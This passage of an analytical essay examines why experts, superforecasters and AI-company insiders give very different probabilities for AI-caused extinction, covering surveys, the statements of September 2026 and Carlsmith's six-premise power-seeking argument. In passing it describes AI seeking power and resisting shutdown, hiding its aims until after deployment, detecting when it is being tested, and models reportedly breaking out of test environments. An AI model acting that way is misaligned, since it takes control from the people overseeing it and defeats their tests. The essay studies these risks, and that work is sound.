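Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the groups disagreed about more than AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They argued that new technology takes longer to build and spread than its makers expect, and that people would respond to early signs of harm. For everyone to die by 2100, many things would have to go wrong in quick succession, and they thought killing people in every remote place would be hard even for a capable enemy. They also distrusted long theoretical arguments about machines that do not yet exist, because nobody can test those arguments and because many past predictions that a technology would transform society looked convincing but failed.

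The concerned group started with what happened when a more intelligent species arrived among less intelligent ones. After humans spread, large mammals died out on most continents. Companies are now trying to build systems far more capable than people without knowing how to control what goals those systems will have. An AI could better achieve almost any goal if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off, an argument known as instrumental convergence. It could therefore push people aside without hating them. On this view, survival requires many things to go right, including a solution to a hard technical problem and restraint among competing developers.

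Both sides multiplied the probabilities of separate steps. Five independent events that each have an even chance will all occur about 3% of the time. The probability of extinction is therefore about 3% if extinction requires all five events, but about 97% if survival does. Real steps are not independent and do not have even chances, but the example shows how much the estimate depends on which outcome a person treats as the default, a choice that studying any single step more closely will not settle.

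A similar calculation shows how little weight the sceptics gave to theory. If someone thinks the argument for catastrophe has a 5% chance of being sound, and that a sound argument would mean a 50% chance of catastrophe by 2100, their estimate should be at least 2.5%. To reach the sceptics' 0.12%, they would have to give the argument less than a one in 400 chance of being sound. That is a very confident rejection of an argument the sceptics could summarise well but had not refuted. Their best reply is that clever people can produce many alarming arguments, and anyone who had given each one a 5% chance would have expected a series of disasters that never happened.

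Each side also thought the other had the burden of proof. Both agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned experts thought it was that people would go on living safely alongside something smarter than themselves. One commenter on the institute's summary argued that worried people need long arguments because they predict a break with the past, while sceptics can point to the past. Another replied that this doesn't make long arguments more reliable, and that a long argument that fails to persuade smart people with a good forecasting record is probably not strong enough.

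That reply is a fair challenge to the concerned group. But a burden of proof decides who wins a debate when the evidence is inconclusive, and a forecaster still has to give a number. A forecaster who estimates 0.12% is claiming more than that the case for danger is unproven, and needs a positive reason to think the past is a good guide to machines more capable than people.

The two groups may have learned these habits from experience. Superforecasters have done well on short-run questions by assuming little change. Alignment researchers work on systems that do not exist yet, so they have to rely on theory. Rosenberg and colleagues list professional training, personality and social incentives among the possible causes, but their project could not separate them.

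### Does learning about AI safety make people worry?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts to see whether knowledge affects their views on existential risk. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Field invited 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

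The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and Field found two clusters of belief. In the first, AI is a controllable tool. People who thought future AI would have no goals of its own also tended to think that its catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn it off. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The clusters show which opinions go together but do not sort the experts into two camps. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that those risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

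Many respondents did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", which concerns how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

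Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, which would mean that people become worried after learning the arguments. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety or work in it, which would also produce a correlation between familiarity and worry. Safety researchers know AI safety terms and worry far more than other experts, so including them would create some correlation even if reading had never changed anyone's mind. Worried people may also have been more willing to answer the survey.

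The survey included a small experiment that could have helped to separate the two readings. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts (three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article) and then repeated the questions. Concern rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. However, reading a text for less than five minutes is a poor substitute for learning a subject, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey.

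The sceptics in the 2023 project are stronger evidence against the learning explanation. They read introductory material on AI risk, questioned specialists and argued for weeks, and their median rose by 0.02 percentage points. But they were not typical, because the institute had picked them for low estimates they could already defend. Researchers who have never encountered the arguments might react differently. A fair test would be to give a random half of such researchers a proper course on AI safety and compare the two halves' estimates months later.

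### When feelings lag behind a stated view

People can also be wrong about what would change their own minds. The concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, yet a few lowered them substantially within weeks because policymakers had started to pay attention. A consistent forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of such changes, because today's estimate is the average of the estimates they might hold later. Someone who says 5% but fully expects to say 20% once AI is more advanced should say 20% now.

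The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies this rule to feelings in the 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. Carlsmith had argued in writing that the risk was substantial, but it felt abstract until powerful language models made it easier to imagine. If a person's stated view already allowed for such models, their arrival is no reason to raise the probability estimate, because the new alarm only brings the person's feelings into line with that view. Carlsmith advises asking how worried we will feel when we can see very advanced AI up close, and worrying that much now.

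This works only if the later feeling is a better guide than the earlier one. Vivid examples make events seem more likely than they are, so some future alarm may be unwarranted, and people shouldn't adopt it in advance. Familiarity could also make people calmer without making AI any safer.

The rule is more useful for checking whether someone's estimates are consistent. A sceptic at 0.12% who would move to 10% after seeing an AI evade shutdown can give that event at most a 1.2% chance. If the event seems more likely than that, either the 0.12% is too low or the 10% is too high.

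## Emotion, identity and interest in insiders' public estimates

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the post drew more than 100 million views within days. Several researchers at AI companies backed him, some with probabilities of their own. These researchers see advanced models before the public does, but their careers, shares, friendships and strong feelings could shape their estimates, and nobody scores those estimates for accuracy.

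### The statements of September 2026

According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and added: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Samuel Marks, who leads the company's scalable oversight work, wrote that extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" could come in the next few years. Neither Coxon nor Marks gave a probability.

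Three weeks later Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in a video for the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research that there was at least a 10% chance AI could lead to human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high" (Reuters in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a figure of 25% a year earlier (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks any figure is a wild guess but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (Scribner, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

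| Speaker | Date | Probability | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | 8 September 2026 | None | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade |
| Hubinger | 8–9 September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | The next decade |
| Nanda | Reported 29 September 2026 | At least 10% | Human extinction | None given |
| Amodei | 17 September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
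| LeCun | Reported 9 September 2026 | None | "Doom", undefined | None given |

An interviewer asked Amodei for his p(doom), which Axios took to mean the chance that AI destroys humanity, but he answered a looser question when he said 25%. He also gave a 75% chance to things going "really, really well". Together, the two figures leave no probability for outcomes in between, so the 25% was probably a round number offered on stage rather than a worked-out estimate.

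Hubinger's 10% and Nanda's 10% may also imply very different levels of risk, because only Hubinger named a period. If the risk is 10% in every decade, it adds up to about 54% by 2100. If nearly all of it comes with the first superintelligent systems, and those arrive within ten years, the total stays close to 10%. Either way, Hubinger's figure is at least nine times the 1.1% median that AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave for extinction from AI by 2050, and it covers a period that ends 14 years sooner.

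News reports then altered some of the claims. Hubinger had used "we" for the belief that AI could kill everyone and "I" for the estimate of a more than 10% chance within a decade. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* attributes to the company the belief that it could happen within a decade. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, rounds "more than 10%" down to 10% and adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in the quoted post. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% refers to human extinction in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) but to "catastrophe" in Lichtenberg's article. Hinton himself told CNN in August 2026 that people who give such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling".

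LeCun went further in October, saying he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Over the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI had both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. LeCun blamed the breakouts on leaky test environments, called Amodei "completely deluded" and called effective altruism "super toxic" (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*).

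### Fear, hope and pride

Fear could raise an estimate of risk. Under the affect heuristic, a frightening technology should seem both more dangerous and less useful. The September warnings don't fit this well, because they came from people who also see large possible benefits. Amodei thinks AI will most likely go very well. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said in another of the Palisade videos that it was anybody's guess whether people would end up "either curing cancer or losing every job or maybe all dead". The experiments on this heuristic did not test AI researchers, so the size of any effect on insiders is unknown.

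Fear may also result from an estimate. Axios' journalists spent months talking to dozens of people at Anthropic and OpenAI, and thought they sounded "increasingly spooked". Fear might be raising those people's estimates, or alarming lab results might have raised both. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to change people's mood without changing what they know. Field's experiment, in which AI experts read short warnings about technology, came fairly close to doing this and found no statistically significant change in their concern.

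Hope usually has the opposite effect, as Yudkowsky found in his own case. But it can also change how much risk a person will accept without changing their estimate. Elon Musk, who has put the risk as high as 20%, said in July 2025 that even if AI turned out badly he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Enthusiasm for building AI is therefore poor evidence that someone thinks it is safe.

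In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport, a computer scientist, guesses that a "technological salvation ideology" (the writer Adam Becker's term) has influenced the heads of AI companies and many of their staff, who expect superintelligence either to heal the world or to destroy it. Such a belief would lead them to assign more probability to both extremes and less to everything in between. Amodei's 75% and 25% fit this pattern exactly. But one answer given on stage is weak evidence of an ideology, and someone could reach the same view without one by reasoning that such a powerful technology is unlikely to have moderate effects.

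The effect of pride depends on what a person is proud of. An engineer may be flattered to think that what they are building could end the world, while a safety researcher may overrate the methods meant to prevent that. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, has admitted that the company is "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Pride in his results does not easily explain this admission, though the admission does make his job look more important.

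Pride in past forecasts may also influence insiders' estimates. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, observes that many insiders bet on AI's progress early and have been "right again and again". He thinks this has made them too sure of their next forecast, that AI will soon improve itself at explosive speed. Their record deserves some weight, since panels of outside experts mostly underestimated AI's progress. But the insiders earned it by predicting what AI would be able to do, not whether it would cause extinction. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, and he has an interest of his own. He supports open models, which anyone can download, and expects severe restrictions on them if somebody uses one for a serious attack.

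### Careers, communities and candour

People who have spent years building AI have a reason to believe it is safe, because otherwise they would have to regret the work. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports Coxon's account that researchers see the hazards clearly and continue because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Someone who reasons this way can hold a 10% estimate and stay in the job without regret, as long as they also believe that the competitors are worse.

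The bias may therefore appear in people's opinions of their rivals and not in their p(doom). In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pressing ahead. According to *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026), he also thinks Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence first because it believes it is the only responsible laboratory. This is one former employee's impression after four months at the company. Safety researchers have a career motive to give higher estimates, since they would lose their field if AI were found to be harmless.

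Loyalty inclines people towards their own group's beliefs. Lambert writes that friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic commonly agree that people at those companies work with a "religious energy", and expects this to distort their forecasts. This is an outsider's anecdote. The 2022 tournament provides slightly better evidence. Its experts gave much higher estimates than its superforecasters and were far more likely to have attended an effective altruism meetup. But people may have joined the movement because they were already worried, so the comparison can't show that membership raised anyone's estimate. Sceptics have loyalties too. LeCun has publicly called a rival deluded, so he would find it embarrassing to move to 10%, just as Coxon would find it embarrassing to move to 0.1%.

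People who are reluctant to look alarmist would give lower estimates in public than in private. Coxon claims to have seen this reluctance directly, writing that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Researchers in the Palisade videos said that laboratories celebrate employees who build new models more than those who urge caution, which would give staff a reason to keep quiet. In 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called himself "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios" but added that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high".

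If this pressure weakens, published estimates can rise without anyone becoming more worried. Lichtenberg argues that the public was more willing to listen in September 2026 because opinion had already turned against data centres in February and March. Insiders may have spoken more freely for the same reason, so the series of high estimates that month is not clear evidence that they had changed their minds. In a community where most people are worried, members may fear looking complacent and give estimates somewhat higher than they believe. Asking the same people for one signed and one anonymous estimate would show which pressure is stronger.

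The wish to avoid a disturbing thought should lower estimates or stop people from making any. Amodei complained in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that everyone assumes both optimists and doomers are exaggerating, and no one asks "what if they're right?" But he wants his audience to believe him, and his complaint doesn't measure how much people avoid the thought. The same wish might also lead people to speak vaguely, since "really, really badly" is easier to say than "everyone dies", but applying this to any particular speaker is speculation.

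### Ten estimates with the information of two

Hubinger, Nanda and Hinton all gave figures of 10% or more, but these don't independently confirm one another, because the field is small and its members read each other's work. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, also backed the September warning. Chivers (2026) notes in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016. Christiano joined OpenAI's board the day after Coxon resigned.

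Following colleagues can be sensible for each person but bad for the group. Suppose two respected researchers say 10%, and a third, whose own reading of the evidence suggests 2%, says 8% out of respect for them. A fourth now sees three people near 10% and follows. The public estimates now barely reflect the third researcher's evidence for a lower number. When people stop using their own judgement altogether and copy the group, economists call it an information cascade.

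A short calculation shows how much information a group can lose. Let each person's error be the gap between their estimate and the one that the available evidence would best support. Suppose each of n people has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The first term comes from errors that everyone shares, such as a mistaken assumption in an essay they have all read, so asking more people shrinks only the second term. With no correlation, averaging ten people's estimates reduces the variance to a tenth. With a correlation of 0.44, it reduces the variance only to 0.44 + 0.056, or about a half, the same as averaging two independent estimates. A hundred people with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

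Estimates of AI risk differ by large factors, so it makes sense to measure their errors as ratios. If one person is typically wrong by a factor of ten, the combined estimate of ten people with independent errors would typically be wrong by a factor of about two. If their errors had a correlation of 0.44, the factor would be about five.

The 0.44 figure is only an illustration, and the true correlation can't be calculated from the estimates. Their spread reflects people's private errors but not their shared ones, so a group that shares many errors looks more accurate than it is. The 59 AI safety leaders who answered a survey in February 2026 were clearly not all copying one number, since their estimates for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%. But nobody went below 5%, while the tournament's superforecasters gave a median of 0.38% for a narrower outcome, extinction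 caused by AI. A shared assumption could explain why no leader went lower, but so could shared knowledge or a guest list of people who were already worried. The superforecasters also talk to each other, and their estimates may have an equally firm upper limit.

Insiders may agree because they share evidence or because they share an error, and outsiders should distinguish the two. If ten employees are alarmed because they have all seen the same unreleased model do something dangerous, their agreement rests on one observation, but that observation may be strong evidence. Outsiders should then count it once and give it a lot of weight. But they usually can't tell whether insiders agree because they have all tested the same model or all heard the same argument.

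Reporters and campaigners add a selection effect. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) lists nine experts who gave warnings, and Palisade set out to collect testimony from worried researchers. Neither collection can show how common the worry is, because a colleague who thinks the risk is 0.1% would have had no reason to appear in either. Lambert thinks a substantial group at the leading laboratories shares Coxon's views but isn't sure it is a majority.

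The size of the audience is no better as evidence. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 carried a very similar message and drew 6.1 million views, while Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Lichtenberg compares the response to Coxon with an availability cascade, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible each time it is repeated. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

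### Are the warnings marketing, and is reassurance self-interest?

Critics say that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. If the critics are right, warnings should come from people who gain by them and should be stronger in public than in private. Coxon's case fits this poorly, because he resigned from Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, and he describes more fear in private than in public. But he still holds shares in OpenAI, which could gain if talk of danger made AI companies in general look powerful.

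Hubinger posted his estimate weeks before a planned stock-market flotation that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Some people took it for calculated fear marketing and others for a blunder. The Information reports that the estimate could complicate the flotation, and admitting that the company has no plan for controlling its future products would be an unusual way to promote it. Anthropic also plans to warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weak evidence of what its executives believe, because companies list remote dangers in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

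Coxon and Hubinger may be sincere, but their employer can still benefit from their statements, because frightened employees make its product seem powerful and its management responsible. The marketing explanation better explains why a company tolerates such statements than why these individuals made them.

The opposite dismissal is that people who call AI safe are protecting their business. If so, we would expect those with the most to lose from regulation to be the calmest, and people to speak up once they leave. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the risks, and Axios counted at least ten people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns by June 2025. But worried people are also the most likely to leave, even if no one pressed them to keep quiet.

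LeCun now runs an AI company, AMI Labs, so he has an interest in reassuring people. But Musk and Amodei have at least as much at stake, and they gave estimates of 20% and 25%. Marks wrote that senior employees at AI companies tend to be more concerned than junior ones. If senior staff own more shares, self-interest would predict the opposite, though the earliest employees may have joined because they were already worried. An interest in protecting the industry also can't explain every sceptic's view. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) dismisses the idea of extinction by 2030 in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, but he has also called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products.

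Showing that a warning about AI was self-interested removes a reason to raise an estimate of the risk, but gives no reason to lower the estimate below where it started. Suppose a reader starts at 2% and thinks a sincere expert is three times as likely to issue a warning if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't (90% against 30%). A warning from someone known to be sincere should move the reader to about 5.8%. If there is an even chance that the speaker is a marketer who would have issued the warning regardless, the reader should move only to 2.9%. If the speaker is certainly a marketer, the reader should stay at 2%. Likewise, showing that a reassurance was self-interested returns a reader to their starting estimate and doesn't show that AI is dangerous.

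Insiders' testimony is more useful when it concerns things they have seen. Marcus thinks part of what Coxon says is speculation, but accepts that Coxon's three years at the two companies qualify him to describe what people there think. Coxon also told Axios that models now detect when someone is testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Outside researchers with access to the models can check that claim. They have no comparable way to check Hubinger's 10%, so anyone who adopts it relies on his judgement as well as his access.

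## Carlsmith's estimate built from six premises

Joe Carlsmith, while working at Open Philanthropy, tried to provide what Hubinger's 10% lacked, which was reasons that outsiders could examine one at a time. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he divides the argument for catastrophe into six premises, gives each a probability and multiplies the probabilities. He did not regard the result as precise, but hoped it would help people who disagreed with him to say where.

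The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. This AI also makes and carries out plans, and understands what it could achieve by gaining power over people. "Advanced planning AI" in the table refers to AI of this kind. Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
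|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build advanced planning AI | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| 3. AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will, but that still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
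| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is a probability of about 5% that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be, so people might survive one.

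Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40% because developers need AI to behave well only in the situations it will actually meet, not in every conceivable one, and he expected testing to expose many problems beforehand. An AI might hide its aims until after deployment, but he thought this would take a fairly specific set of incentives. He also gave the fifth premise 40%, because $1 trillion of damage is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control.

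### Small shifts that multiply

Raising the third premise by ten percentage points, to 50%, increases the final estimate from 5.1% to 6.4%. Raising each of the first five premises by ten points increases it to 12%, and lowering each of them by ten points reduces it to 1.8%. Modest differences on each premise can therefore change the final estimate more than sixfold.

A gloomy or cheerful temperament pushes a forecaster's errors on all the premises in the same direction, so they cancel out less than unrelated errors would. Carlsmith reported that his own central estimate moved between about 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood. When he used the lowest and highest figures he found reasonable for every premise, his overall estimate ranged from about 1% to 40%.

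In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates treats the probabilities themselves as uncertain and gets a best estimate of 1.6%, with the risk more likely than not to be below 3%. But the average risk can be above 3% even when the risk is probably below it, and decisions about how much to spend on precautions should depend on the average. For example, if someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the right figure is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 41%, the risk is very probably below 3%, but the average is 5%.

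### Why Carlsmith moved above 10%

In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (2022), Carlsmith says that he has raised his probabilities for premises two to five and now puts the overall probability above 10%. He had not settled on new figures, but raising each of the four by less than a fifth, to 95%, 47%, 77% and 47%, is enough to bring it to 10%.

Carlsmith explained the reason in his 2023 essay on predictable changes of mind. If the AI has a 65% chance of arriving and the overall chance of catastrophe is 5%, then the chance of catastrophe once it has arrived is about 8%. When he imagined facing such machines, he expected to be "more than 8% scared".

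Carlsmith therefore let his feeling about the whole question overrule an estimate that was supposed to improve on such feelings. Comparing the two was still a fair consistency check, because his premises implied the 92% and he found that he didn't believe it. But he couldn't tell from the mismatch whether the premises or the feeling was wrong, and he might instead have concluded that his fear was exaggerated. He had already warned in the report that the people he discussed AI with most, including his friends and colleagues, were heavily selected for being worried about it.

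In November 2025, Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic and put the probability of AI destroying humanity's future in double digits. He gave no deadline or breakdown by premise, so this figure can't be compared directly with his original 5%.

### Where reviewers and superforecasters disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked for reviews of the draft, and Carlsmith collected them in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). The twelve reviewers' estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. Neel Nanda gave 9%, and in 2026 he said that the chance of extinction was at least 10%.

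In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to estimate probabilities for the same premises. They first answered alone, then questioned each other's views on a shared platform and made final forecasts in May. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their medians. The table compares these with the estimates of four of the reviewers: the philosophers David Wallace and David Thorstad, an anonymous software engineer, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

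| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Wallace | Engineer | Thorstad | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI is feasible | 65% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 75% | 77% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Safe AI is much harder | 40% | 58% | 30% | 80% | 0.1% | 75% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 75% | 90% | 0.5% | 95% |
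| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | No answer | 70% | 98% | 98% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 0.00002% | 65% |

Wallace and the engineer both arrived at 2%, but Wallace doubted that the AI would arrive by 2070, while the engineer doubted that it would do much damage. If both became certain that it would arrive in time, and changed nothing else, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17% and the engineer's only to 2.5%. A single p(doom) figure would have hidden this difference. Comparing the premises also shows that most of the enormous gap between Carlsmith's and Thorstad's estimates comes from two of them, the third and the fifth.

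The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplying the probabilities of the first four gives a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 2070 on their figures and 14% on his. Their main disagreement is about what would happen next, as it was between AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that humanity would permanently lose power if power-seeking AI did that much damage, and the superforecasters gave 5%.

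They also gave only a 40% chance that permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this largely an ethical question, on which a good forecasting record carries less weight. Replacing their 40% with his 95% would raise the product of their medians from 0.2% to 0.5%.

That product is well below their overall estimate of 1%. Such a gap can appear even when nobody has made a mistake, because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' products. Suppose one person gives two premises probabilities of 20% and 90%, a second gives them 90% and 20%, and a third gives both 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. But the three people's own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%.

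The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. If it did, they thought there was a 6% chance that it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Carlsmith notes that the 40% is compatible with their 80% for advanced planning AI because the definitions differ, but he wonders whether they differ enough to justify so large a gap.

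The forecasts moved Carlsmith only a little, because the forecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him, he was unsure how far to trust forecasters on long-term questions, and he had already allowed for thoughtful people being less worried than he was. He accepted that he should lower his estimate somewhat, because higher forecasts would have led him to raise it.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

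Some reviewers thought the six-step method itself had lowered the estimate. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky had argued that listing the stages on the way to an outcome and multiplying their probabilities can give a misleadingly small answer. His example was the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of passing each. After Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

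Yudkowsky identifies three errors. People avoid giving any stage a very high probability, so adding stages can make almost any outcome look unlikely. They fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had already happened. They also overlook ways to reach the outcome without passing through every stage.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who put the risk at 77% or more, made the first criticism of Carlsmith's report. Soares (2021) argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that someone trying to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%. Multiplying the steps then gives 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject. Soares's own answers show a milder version of the effect, coming to 77% in three steps and 69% in six.

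Carlsmith also tried a three-step version, with premises at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he was used to thinking in six premises and deliberately kept his figures consistent.

The second error can be large when one cause affects several steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that society handles new dangers badly. If it does, each of four steps towards disaster has an 80% chance of happening; otherwise, each has a 20% chance. Each step considered alone has a 50% chance, so a forecaster who ignores the shared cause multiplies four 50% figures and gets 6%. But each step that happens is evidence that society is handling dangers badly, which makes the next step more likely. The successive probabilities should be 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%, which multiply to about 21%.

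In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith agreed that something like general incompetence or very rapid AI progress could link his premises in this way. He was also considering raising his estimate for premise five, since AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage might well be able to do far worse. But he saw no reason for the technical difficulty of making AI safe to depend on when AI arrives or how well society responds.

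Carlsmith also accepts the third error, and calls his estimate a lower bound. It leaves out, for example, cases where scientists build dangerous AI out of curiosity, without strong incentives. He suggests adding a percentage point or two for such cases, and doubts that they make up most of the risk from power-seeking AI.

Carlsmith's 5% covers only disasters that involve AI seeking power, so quoting it as a complete p(doom) misuses it. It leaves out other disasters, such as people using AI to do terrible things, which could matter just as much. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, estimates that if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, there is a 6% chance of existential catastrophe through loss of control and a 12% chance from all AI-related causes.

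### When an argument really does need every step

The opposite danger is that a vivid chain of events, such as the one in Carlsmith's report, seems more likely than it is, as in the Linda problem. Carlsmith had some of this doubt himself. The argument struck him as "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. Asking for a probability at every step makes readers notice how many things have to happen.

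Carlsmith's main reply to Soares is that some claims do require many things to be true. His example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. It would be silly to reject a tiny probability for this just because it came from multiplying. He thinks an argument should be broken into as many premises as it needs, and that a hidden cause driving several of them should be its own premise.

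Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, says that estimates from such breakdowns may be low because the method is biased, or because catastrophe really does require several separate things to happen. Sempere is uneasy about people who consider only the first explanation, and leans towards the second for AI.

Soares's remedy is to divide the path to safety into steps as well. Carlsmith had restated his argument in positive terms, but in that version humanity is safe if any one of his six premises fails, so it gives 95% for the same reason that the original gives 5%. Soares instead supposes that survival until 2070 requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Someone who gave these 50%, 75% and 60% would put survival at only 22.5%. (Soares offered the figures as an illustration, not as his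 own view.)

In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland (2022) makes a similar complaint. Lifland thinks people may underestimate the risk if they ask how humanity avoids catastrophe instead of how it reaches a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Lifland's own estimate was 30%.

Carlsmith found Soares's version helpful but doubted that survival requires all three conditions. If he is right, estimating humanity's overall chance of survival also requires estimating its chance when at least one condition fails, which greatly affects the result. Assuming humanity certainly survives when all three hold, its overall chance is 61% if it has a 50% chance when at least one fails, and 92% if it has a 90% chance.

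Even so, the exercise can expose an inconsistency. A person who gives 5% to catastrophe in one breakdown and 22.5% to survival in the other has left 72.5% unaccounted for and must revise at least one of the estimates. But listing routes to disaster has its own bias, toward high totals, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains. Someone who lists six independent routes and gives each 10%, reluctant to go lower, will arrive at 47%. If each route really had a 3% chance, the total would be 17%.

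### Does dividing a forecast make it more accurate?

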